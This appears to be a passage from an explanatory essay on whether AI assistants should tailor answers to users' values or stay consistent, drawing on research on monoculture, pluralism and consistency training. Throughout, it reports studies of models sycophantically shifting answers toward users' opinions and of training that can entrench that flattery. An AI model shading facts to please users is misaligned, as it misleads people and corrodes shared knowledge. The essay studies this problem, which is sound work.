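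A user's request does not justify every kind of adaptation. If a user asked an assistant to support their views whatever the evidence, the answer would still be a poor guide to what is true.

### Recommendations that state the values behind them

"Vote yes" is a different recommendation from "vote yes if you care more about safety than about travel time". Anyone can check the second one, including people who care more about travel time, and it still makes sense to someone who sees it in a screenshot. Someone who sees only "vote yes" can't tell which value it relies on or whose value it is.

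Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose the best estimates are that each year expansion would prevent 10 injuries and add 4,000 hours to the journeys of people who cannot walk far, or 400 hours for each injury prevented. A cyclist tells the assistant that preventing an injury would be worth up to 1,000 hours of extra travel, and a wheelchair user sets the limit at 100. The assistant gives them both all of these estimates, then tells the cyclist that their priorities favor voting yes and the wheelchair user that theirs favor voting no. The recommendations depend on these priorities and not on who is asking.

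Uncertainty makes the case harder. Suppose the measure could prevent anywhere from 5 to 20 injuries, which works out to between 200 and 800 hours per injury prevented. The cyclist and the wheelchair user should get the same recommendations as before. But a shopkeeper whose limit is 500 hours should vote yes if the true figure is 20 injuries and no if it is 5. An assistant that wanted to please the shopkeeper could quote whichever end of the range led to the answer they seemed to hope for. The shopkeeper would have asked for the recommendation, and the assistant would have labeled it and based it on a defensible estimate, but it would still be tailored. Stating the values is therefore enough only if the assistant also gives every user the full range of estimates.

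Few people express their priorities in hours per injury. If someone says only that access matters most to them, the assistant has to turn this into a weight, and it can easily choose one that produces a welcome result. It should show the weight it used and let the user change it. Liscio and colleagues' experiment suggests that a recommendation's label can also become false, so that by the tenth turn a recommendation described as following the user's values may follow the assistant's instead.

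### Advice about one's own life and claims about the world

Personalization seems least troubling when a decision mainly affects the person making it. Someone choosing between a secure job and an adventurous one should get advice that reflects how much they value security. But that advice also relies on facts, such as how many people lose their jobs in each field, and the assistant should report these the same way whatever the user values. Likewise, a cautious person may act on a 30% chance of harm that a bolder one would ignore, but both need to know that the chance is 30%.

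Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system leaves purely factual questions alone. But it steers whole answers, so when it treats a question such as "Have the tariffs been good for the country?" as value-laden, the steering can also affect the factual sentences in the answer. Detecting this requires knowing which claims are true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that agreeing with a user's correct claim is helpful rather than sycophantic. An assistant can also be too agreeable about values, and *OP-Bench* (2026) tests separately whether a personalized assistant accepts a user's false statements and whether it goes along with exaggerated claims about values.

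Voting is hard to place on either side of the distinction because it is a personal decision that also helps decide which rules other people will live under. A defender of personalization can reply that citizens are entitled to vote according to their own values, so an assistant may help them do it. That is a good reason to personalize the recommendation, but it doesn't support personalizing the account of what a policy does, because voters need a shared account to argue with one another.

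### The reply from the consistency side

People who demand consistency have little reason to object to the assistant giving the cyclist and the wheelchair user different answers. The assistant gives both voters the same facts and applies the same rule to their different priorities. By definition, an answer is audience-dependent only if it changes while the relevant circumstances stay the same, and openly stated priorities are relevant to a recommendation.

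They object to assistants that infer a user's priorities from memory and, without saying so, use them to choose which facts to mention. The wheelchair user might then read three paragraphs about access and nothing about injuries. Even if the recommendation fitted their values perfectly, they would be unprepared to talk with the cyclist and would have no chance to discover that preventing injuries mattered more to them than they had thought. A user's stated values may be a first guess, and an assistant that reasons only from them makes that guess harder to revise.

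Defenders of adaptive assistants can concede that facts, estimates and levels of confidence should be the same for everyone, and that assistants should not infer people's politics to answer contested questions. They can also require an assistant to mention the main considerations against its recommendation and to show, on request, what it would recommend to someone with different priorities. A company could adopt these rules at the second of Kirk and colleagues' three levels. These concessions don't undermine the argument that people differ in their values, because that argument is only about recommendations.

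Defenders cannot give up the user's right to a recommendation based on the user's own priorities. This leaves a disagreement about someone who knowingly asks for only one side, such as a campaign volunteer who wants the best arguments for car-free streets. A defender would want the assistant to supply them because the request is explicit. Someone who puts consistency first could agree if the assistant labeled them as one side's case and would write the opposing case just as well for anyone who asked.

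## The case against one voice for everyone

When an assistant gives everyone the same facts and estimates, any mistake in them spreads to all its users. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, according to The Argument. Critics of the demand for consistency fear that a single voice on that scale would make whole countries wrong about the same things and give its owner great power over public opinion.

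### What people lose by sharing an adviser

Suppose three town councilors want to know whether the tariffs raised the price of washing machines. Each asks a different adviser, and they accept the majority answer. Each adviser is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five advisers, it would be right 94.2% of the time.

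If the councilors all consult one assistant that gives everyone the same verdict, they will always agree, and will be right 80% of the time. Adding councilors does not help, because each new opinion is a copy of the first. Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

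An assistant that echoes its users gives the councilors different answers, but this variety doesn't make up for the lost accuracy. In the washing machine example, the echoing assistant is right only 62% of the time if users' leanings are as likely to be wrong as right. Even if the leanings and the assistant's own mistakes are independent from one councilor to the next, a majority of three is right only 67.7% of the time. The council would need 13 members for its majority to be right more often than the single consistent assistant.

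In practice, people who decide things together often share a leaning, and mistakes that follow a shared belief don't cancel out the way unrelated mistakes tend to. If all three councilors lean the same way, their majority is right 61% of the time, and adding like-minded members lowers the figure. A party caucus of a thousand would almost always hear that it had been right all along, so it would be right only about half the time.

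### Relying too heavily on a public source

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, proved that even perfectly rational people can give a public source too much weight. Each person in their model wants to act on the true state of the world but also wants to stay close to what everyone else does. Everyone sees a public signal *y*, and each person also has a private signal *x*ᵢ that nobody else sees. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α, private signals have precision β, and people put weight *r* on matching each other, then each person's best action is

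*a*ᵢ = [α*y* + β(1 − *r*)*x*ᵢ] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]

When *r* is 0, people weight each signal by its precision. As *r* rises, they give more weight to the public signal, because it better predicts what others will do.

Suppose people are estimating what the tariffs cost a typical household. Their own estimates are typically off by $50 and an assistant's public estimate by $100, so their private information is four times as precise. Giving the assistant's estimate its ideal weight of one fifth would cut their typical error to about $45. But if *r* is 0.75, people give it a weight of one half, and their typical error rises to $56, which is worse than the $50 they would have without the assistant.

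The harm occurs only if people care more about matching each other than about being right (*r* above 0.5) and their private information is more precise than the public source. Morris and Shin's formulas imply that a public source is worse than none if α is less than (2*r* − 1)β. In the tariff example, the assistant would therefore start to help once its typical error fell below about $71. Making an existing public source slightly more accurate does harm only under a stricter condition, that β is greater than α/[(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)]. Whatever the value of *r*, this requires private information to be more than eight times as precise as the public source. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2005) called the model "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con".

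Most citizens know little first-hand about a tariff's national effects, so a moderately accurate assistant would probably help them. The danger is greater on local questions, such as whether a new road has hurt the shops on it. Shopkeepers know a good deal about that, but may defer to the assistant because they expect everyone else to. In the model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so agreement has no value to society. Agreement does have value in public debate, because people who accept the same figure can move on to arguing about what to do. Some people also want to stand apart from others, like a reporter looking for a story nobody else has. According to *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007), this motive instead makes people less sensitive to public information.

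The case against a single source is stronger when only the average of people's actions matters, as is roughly true in an election. Private errors then cancel out, while the public error remains. The average of 1,000 independent estimates, each typically off by $50, would be off by less than $2. If everyone gave half the weight to the assistant's figure, the average would be off by about $50. Morris and Shin caution that real people's private information has elements in common, so its errors would not cancel as fully. They add that people have less reason to gather their own information if they will give it little weight.

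### One slant and one owner

A consistent slant can matter even if it changes few minds. Suppose half the voters in a referendum consult the same assistant, and it moves 2% of them from "no" to "yes". That is 1% of all voters, so the margin shifts by two percentage points. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) notes that eight of the 48 Swiss referenda it studied had margins below three points. An assistant that echoed its users would push the two sides in opposite directions, and in an evenly divided electorate the pushes would roughly cancel out.

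The owner of an assistant can also change its answers quickly. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". As Brookings recounts, Elon Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead.

Broader changes are harder to control. In *Consensus machines*, an essay published by Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes how Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" soon after Musk's company instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Hausfather suggests that few large businesses would want their brand associated with such a product, which gives owners a commercial reason for restraint. But a company could learn to slant a model's answers on a few subjects without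 making its other answers worse.

Tailoring gives a dishonest owner more power, because the owner could slant only the answers that undecided voters receive. A journalist who tested the assistant might see nothing wrong. If an assistant gives everyone the same answer, a slant does more damage but is easier to discover, because anyone can find out what the assistant is telling the public by asking it.

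### Varying answers without looking at the asker

Distributional pluralism varies answers without tailoring them. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population *G* if it is as likely as that population to give each answer. For a question *x* and every possible answer *y*,

P(*y* | *x*, model) = P(*y* | *x*, *G*)

Researchers measure how far a model falls short by the distance between its distribution of answers and the population's. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to make the two distributions match. If 60% of a population says yes and a model always does, 40% of the model's answers would have to change, so the distance is 0.4. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", moving an answer by one step adds less to the distance than moving it from one end to the other.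 The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers and can range from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no answers. It is 0.24 for the model that always says yes.

If 60% of the population would answer yes to a question, a model that matched the population would say yes to 60% of users and no to 40%. Two users would get different answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, but the answer would not depend on who asked, since a Democrat and a Republican would have the same 60% chance of hearing yes. This is attractive because some users would still hear the minority's answer, which none would if the assistant always gave the most popular one.

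Such an assistant would still be a poor shared reference point. Two neighbors who consulted it to settle an argument would get opposite answers almost half the time. On a factual question, a single answer would be evidence about the world only to the extent that public opinion was accurate. It would also be weak evidence of public opinion, because "yes" is a likely answer whether 60% or 90% of people agree. A user would have to ask the question about 90 times to estimate the split to within ten percentage points.

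Reporting the whole distribution avoids these problems. Every user gets the same answer, "60% of adults say yes and 40% say no," and learns about the minority. Sampling one opinion at a time shows the minority's answer to 40% of users and hides it from the rest. Sampling makes more sense for the purposes Sorensen and colleagues mainly have in mind, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before running it.

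They also point out that matching a population means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that many open-ended questions have no survey data to match. Someone also has to choose the population, and choosing a different one for each country would make the answers depend on the audience again, as with Overton windows.

Training may already push assistants away from this kind of variation. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 on controversial yes-or-no questions. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, most answers took one side, and the side often changed between attempts. Afterward, most answers presented both sides and changed less. Llama 2 is an old model, but the comparison shows that an assistant can become more consistent without dropping views.

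### Do different assistants make different mistakes?

The councilors' gain from consulting three advisers depends on the advisers making unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

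Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table uses a simple model to show how correlation would affect three assistants that are each right 80% of the time. The assistants share one answer on some fraction of questions and answer the rest independently, so the correlation between any two assistants' mistakes equals that fraction.

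| Share of questions with a common answer | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| 77% | 82.2% | 89% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

At 77%, most of the gain from consulting three assistants disappears. Unanimous answers also become misleading, because users who assume the assistants are independent will be 98.5% sure when they should be 82.5% sure.

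Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. By that measure, forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors because they all faced the same outcomes. Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus and detected no influence, though the test was too small to rule one out.

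Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) give a more general reason for doubt in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models may fail together because some questions are hard. When they allowed for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess correlation disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, even those seemed unrelated. The explanation matters less to someone who pools answers, because three assistants that all fail on a hard question still give the councilors three wrong answers.

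Studies of political opinions and values also disagree about how similar models are. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found that the leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians within a single party did (92.3% versus 88.6%). Barmettler calls the apparent choice between them a "diversity illusion". But when eight leading models voted on the 48 referenda in German, their share of yes votes ranged from 6% for Grok to 65% for Llama. The yes-or-no format made disagreements look larger, but it cannot explain that range. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models agreed on some topics and split on others. For example, only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands.

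Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had five American and five Chinese models choose among actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, and counted how often each model chose actions that expressed each of ten values. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each person answered only about 107 questions and most models answered 15,000, so chance affected the human profiles much more. Two models with identical profiles could also choose differently in many individual dilemmas. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a different moral questionnaire and found that models differed from one another, and more so as capability increased.

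The evidence from open-ended writing is just as disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' responses to the same open-ended request were 71% to 82% similar on average. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that responses to one request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded a similarity score of 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the responses still included a river.

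Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, come closer to the questions that matter for public debate. They split 1.7 million responses from 27 models into single factual claims, then measured variety by calculating how many equally common claims would be just as diverse. Variety had grown substantially over three years, but every model offered less of it than the first 40 pages of a Google search. Larger models offered less variety than smaller ones, and letting a model search the web increased variety.

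### Several consistent assistants or one that varies

People could have both consistency and variety by using several assistants, each of which gives all its users the same answer. If an owner changed one assistant overnight, the change would affect only that assistant's users and would stand out against the others' answers. Disagreement between assistants would also show users when to look further. If three independent assistants are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 98.5% of the time when all three agree, but only 80% of the time when they split two to one.

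A single assistant whose answers vary offers much less. A user who asks a distributional assistant the same question repeatedly and takes the majority answer will get the most popular opinion, right or wrong. A user who does this with an echoing assistant will mostly get their own view back. If the variation is random noise, asking again reduces the noise but not any mistake built into the model.

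Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that variety between models can also help preserve their knowledge. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly retrained them on text the whole group had written. A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average performance. Companies train far larger models and keep adding human writing. Variety still helped when Hodel and West mixed in 10% original text each round.

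Using several brands does not guarantee independent advice, because their models may share training data and mistakes. Asking a second assistant to check the first may not help either. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Councilors who want independent advice might do better to give one assistant customs records and another store prices than to ask two brands the same question without any data.

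The other danger is that people will choose assistants that share their politics. Hausfather hopes that language models will bring people back to a common set of facts, but fears that users will seek out models trained to reinforce their views. Some companies already offer them. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate the American parties from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined, but Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. If Democrats and Republicans each had their own consistent assistant, they would be as divided as if one assistant tailored its answers to each group. They would at least know they were using different sources, and either group could open the other's assistant and read its answers.

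## Which parts of an answer should stay the same for everyone

Anyone who compares two answers has to decide which differences matter. That depends on which changes in the question or the asker should affect the answer.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function is *invariant* under a change if the change leaves its output alone. Let *x* stand for a question together with whatever the assistant knows about the asker, and *f*(*x*) for the substance of the answer. Let *g* be a change to the input, such as replacing "I'm a Democrat" with "I'm a Republican". The assistant is invariant under *g* if, for every *x*,

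*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

A function is *equivariant* if its output changes with the input according to a fixed rule, *g′*:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*f*(*x*))

For example, if someone asks "Were the tariffs unjustified?" instead of "Were the tariffs justified?", a "yes" should become a "no", and the reasons should stay the same. Both equations apply to the probabilities of different answers, so when *g* is a change of audience, invariance means that these probabilities don't depend on the audience.

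*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training misses failures of this kind because it scores each answer separately. The answers given to a Democrat and a Republican may both look sensible until someone compares them. The paper proposes scoring related answers together, with 0 if they have the required relation and −1 if they don't.

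In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that objective facts are invariant under certain transformations. He argued that this property explains three features people usually associate with objective facts, which are that they can be reached from different angles, that different observers agree on them, and that they hold whatever anyone believes or wants. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds measure different distances and times between two events, but they all calculate the same spacetime interval. By analogy, a tariff's effect on prices is the same whether a Democrat or a Republican looks into it. But the account depends on knowing which transformations count, and although physicists can discover this for space and time, people have to argue about it for answers to political questions.

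### Eight changes and what should follow from them

The table gives a proposed standard for eight changes. "Same" means the same as before the change, apart from random differences in wording.

| What changes | Facts | Confidence | Selection of evidence | Value verdict | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Same | Same | Same, unless circumstances matter | Same, unless the user asks for advice based on their own priorities | Free |
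| The opinion the user states | Same | Same, unless the opinion is evidence | Same, plus a reply to the opinion | Same | Free |
| Wording, with the same meaning | Same | Same | Same | Same | Free |
| Order of the options | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Language | Same | Same | Same, though the sources may differ | Same | Free |
| The parties in the question | Those true of each party | By the same standard | By the same standard | By the same standard | Same |
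| Asking again | Same | Same | Same | Same | Free |
| Time | Up to date | Follows new evidence | Follows new evidence | Changes only for a reason | Free |

A person's political party has no bearing on the price of washing machines, so it should not affect the facts an answer gives or how confidently it states them. Pres and colleagues suggest checking this by changing the clues about the user's background in a chat history while keeping the question and everything relevant to it the same. They would let values vary with a profile that the user has supplied or agreed to. Tone can vary more freely, but words such as "clearly" and "arguably" express confidence as well as style, so they should stay the same.

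When a user states an opinion, an assistant may reply with evidence that it would not mention unprompted to another user. This is fair if someone with the opposite opinion would get an equally frank reply.

*Wording and order.* If two questions mean the same thing, the assistant has no reason to answer them differently. Older models often did anyway. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ten paraphrases of each of 600 factual and reasoning questions. The variation in its answers averaged 1.01 bits, about as much as if they had split evenly between two options. When the researchers asked the model to choose the better of two texts and then swapped the order of the texts, it changed its choice 51% of the time. Order matters in politics too, since a question about candidates has to name one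 of them first.

An assistant should give the same account of an event in every language, because translating a question does not change what happened. It can cite Polish newspapers to a Polish speaker if they support that account. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that switching languages changed the answers more than any other variation tested.

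If the parties in a question are swapped, the answer should swap them too and otherwise stay the same, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way. Suppose someone asks whether a Democratic president may impose tariffs without Congress, then asks the same about a Republican. The assistant should apply one standard to both. Its tone should also match here, so it should not mock one and excuse the other. Models often fail this test when the user is one of the parties. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that in 48% of moral conflicts, 11 models sided with the user whichever side the user took.

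Researchers who test consistency with paired questions have to choose the pairs carefully. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* includes the questions "Should men and women have the same rights?" and "Should men have more rights than women?", and a model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. The paper also pairs "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis. Someone could consistently answer yes to both, so a test that required opposite answers would wrongly mark that position as inconsistent.

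When a user asks the same question again, the answer may use different words and different examples of equal weight, but the verdict should stay the same. If it changes, the user learns that the first verdict was partly luck. An assistant that finds a question close should say so every time, instead of giving a firm "yes" on some days and a firm "no" on others.

*Time.* Answers about tariffs should change when the tariffs do, or when better data become available. The assistant should give the date of its information, so that someone who asked in March and someone who asked in November can see why their figures differ. A change without such an explanation, like Grok's overnight switch from misinformation to low birth rates, violates invariance even if everyone who asks on a given day gets the same answer.

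### When the user's opinion is evidence

A model that moves a little toward a user's opinion is not necessarily flattering them, since the user may know something about the question. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable movement from sycophancy by asking models for probabilities under three conditions. The first prompt contained no opinion, the second said that a third party, identified only by a common first name, believed some outcome would occur, and the third presented that belief as the user's own with "I believe".

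If a model moves further when an opinion comes from the user than when the same opinion comes from the third party, the content of the opinion cannot explain the difference. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. Atwell and colleagues measured the movement in log odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. The table converts their average shifts into the probability a model would reach if it started at 50%.

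| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

These percentages also show how reliable a person would have to be to justify each shift. GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted as if users were right 60% of the time and strangers 58%. Most of that shift was therefore a response to hearing an opinion from anyone, but an ordinary sycophancy test would have counted it as sycophancy. The small Llama models shifted their answers toward users' opinions but not strangers', which no reasonable view of evidence explains.

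Atwell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Mentioning one outsider's opinion and no opposing one may suggest that the user agrees with it, so some of the movement toward the third party could also be sycophancy. On the other hand, a user may know more about their own negotiation than a stranger does, so their opinion may deserve more weight.

*BASIL* also checks whether a model's final probability follows from its own earlier statements. The model estimates how likely a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach. Adding the user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had moved too far on the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as being right for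 the wrong reason. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by about 10 percentage points in the first case and fell by about 10 in the second. Because the target probability ignores the user's opinion, this measure would also penalize a model for taking a well-informed user's opinion into account.

Training the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates cut the extra shift for users from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds, but raised the shift for third parties from about zero to 0.66. The model therefore stopped favoring the user mainly by becoming easier for everyone to sway.

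On contested questions, a reasonable rule is to give a user's opinion the weight it would deserve from an equally informed stranger. On a national question such as the effect of tariffs, one person's bare opinion deserves almost none, because everyone already knows that millions of people are on each side. But a shopkeeper's report that a supplier raised prices by 12% the week the tariff began is evidence. The assistant should take it into account, say so, and give it the same weight whether the shopkeeper supports or opposes the tariffs.

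### Local law and short answers

In the United States, whether abortion is legal at 15 weeks depends on the state, so an assistant should change the legal part of its answer when the state changes. Two people in Texas should get the same account of Texas law whatever their politics. Whether abortion should be legal does not depend on where the asker lives, so that part of the answer should stay the same. If the assistant inferred the location from account data, it should name the state it assumed, because the user may be traveling or asking on behalf of a relative.

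Some laws restrict which answers a company may give without changing which answer is true. Several governments, for instance, prescribe how maps must show a disputed border. A company that obeys such a law changes its map for a reason unrelated to who has the better claim to the territory. It may have no choice, but it can tell users that the law limits what the map shows, so that they know to look elsewhere.

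Short answers have to leave things out. Suppose an assistant has room for only two of a tariff's five effects. It could rank the effects in advance, for example by how much money is at stake, and cut from the bottom of the list rather than choose effects to suit the user. Two users who asked for different lengths could then compare answers without finding a conflict.

Ranking effects the same way for everyone still requires a judgment about what matters most. Ranking by money puts higher prices above the loss of a few hundred jobs, and people who care most about those jobs will object. The top two effects might also both be harmful when the next three are beneficial, so a short answer that lists only the top two would leave a worse impression than a longer one. The assistant can reduce both problems by saying how it chose the effects and adding a sentence about what it left out.

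### What a perfectly consistent assistant can still get wrong

An assistant would be invariant if it wrongly told everyone that foreign exporters had paid the whole cost of a tariff. It would also be invariant if it refused to discuss tariffs with anyone, or told everyone that "the effects are complex and people disagree". Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained only for consistency could learn to give such cautious answers, because a model that says very little is unlikely to contradict itself.

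A model can look politically balanced even when its answers don't reflect a position. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied how language models answer the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. When researchers rotate the order of the options, a model that answers at random will have an average score at the exact center, and so will one that always picks the first option. Small models that scored near the center may therefore have had no political position.

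To be trustworthy, an assistant needs at least three properties besides consistency. The first is *accuracy*, which rules out the claim about exporters. The second is *calibration*, which means that claims given an 80% chance turn out to be true about 80% of the time. An assistant that tells everyone it is 90% sure of claims of which only 60% are true is consistent but poorly calibrated. The third is *responsiveness to reasons*, which means changing an answer when someone supplies a good reason to change it. If a user shows the assistant a corrected set of customs records and it repeats the old figure it gives everyone else, it is ignoring evidence as well as resisting pressure.

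Calibration alone does not make answers informative. If half the claims in a test are true, an assistant that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing. The Brier score distinguishes this assistant from a more informative one. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. An assistant that is 80% sure and right 80% of the time scores 0.16, while one that is 90% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%.

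No such score exists for questions of value. An assistant may reasonably decline to give a verdict on them, as long as it declines for everyone and still provides the relevant facts.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model to ignore a user's opinion without telling it the right answers. In the method that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a sentence to the question in which the user suggests an answer, and train the model to give its original response anyway. In symbols, training minimizes

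−log P(plain answer | question with the user's opinion)

which is small when the model is likely to repeat its plain answer despite the opinion. They chose the suggested answers at random, so some were correct. Otherwise, the model might have learned to contradict users instead of ignoring them.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 10,000 examples and tested it on new kinds of question. To allow for mistakes the model would have made anyway, they measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. The training reduced this excess from 23 percentage points to 3. Training the model instead on its own answers to questions without such suggestions reduced it only to 16. The first method also reduced the average effect of eight other influences that the training had not covered by 37%.

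The training improved consistency for only some of the things an answer should ignore. The trained model was no more consistent across paraphrases than before, and swapping the order of two texts still changed its choice 49% of the time. A model apparently has to learn each row of the table more or less separately. The trained model's accuracy also fell from 52% to 45% on tasks where it was supposed to repeat a user's mistake.

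Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The second method trains the model to process a question with an opinion attached in nearly the same way as the plain question. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied activations from the plain question into a small Gemma model as it read the question with the opinion, the share of cases in which it avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Training with either method reduced sycophancy about equally in Google's Gemma and Gemini models, and neither damaged the models' general knowledge.

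*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a later improvement to the training. The model answers a version of the question that includes the user's opinion. A frozen copy, which is given only the plain question, then scores each piece of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to write it. The model learns from its current mistakes instead of imitating a fixed set of old responses. Across three models, the rate of choosing a wrong answer suggested by the user was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after the older method and 8.1% after the new one.

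The remaining 8.1% consisted mainly of errors that the models would have made for anyone, not sycophancy. When Han and colleagues subtracted how often the models chose the same wrong answers to plain questions, the effect of the user's suggestion was only 1 to 3 percentage points.

Consistency training does not remove those errors, because its target is the model's answer to the plain question. If a model gets 80% of plain questions right and 60% when users push it toward a mistake, perfect consistency training would raise the second figure to 80%. The other 20% of answers would be wrong for everyone, including users whose objections might previously have led the model to the right answer. Irpan and colleagues recognize that their method assumes good behavior on plain prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

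In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when that assumption fails. They first made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The models then tended to confirm incorrect answers too. When the researchers applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The method from Chua and colleagues raised it by 10 percentage points on average, and the activation-based method raised it by 19.

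The results are compatible with the earlier successes. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants that rarely flattered users when the prompt contained no opinion, while Africa and Mani's models often did. The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in a Llama model without the usual assistant training, but the average change was close to zero in the version with that training. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means first and testing the model again afterward.

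The experiments on sycophancy used questions with known answers, but a model's default answer to a political question may have a slant that no answer key would reveal. If the default answer on gun control gives only the left-leaning arguments, consistency training would make the model give those arguments to everyone, including conservatives who previously heard the other side. This would satisfy the demand for invariance but strengthen the objection to a single voice. Developers could avoid this by choosing a better target before training, such as an answer that people on both sides have rated as fair.

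They also have to keep rewarding useful content. Pres and colleagues suggest adding consistency to the usual training goal, with a weight λ that sets how much it counts:

total score = ordinary score + λ × consistency score

If λ is too small, the model will keep adapting to its users, and if it is too large, bland answers will score best. Pres and colleagues do not want perfectly consistent models, and they say nobody yet knows when this kind of training makes models too rigid.

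### How to test an assistant

A fair test has to separate the effect of the asker from the model's randomness. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same under every change tested. But the researchers put each wording to a model only once, at a setting that encourages varied answers, so the stance in some of the other 98 combinations might have changed even if they had repeated the same question.

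Debevc and colleagues separate the two sources by splitting the variance of a model's score, *C*, across many versions of a prompt, *s*:

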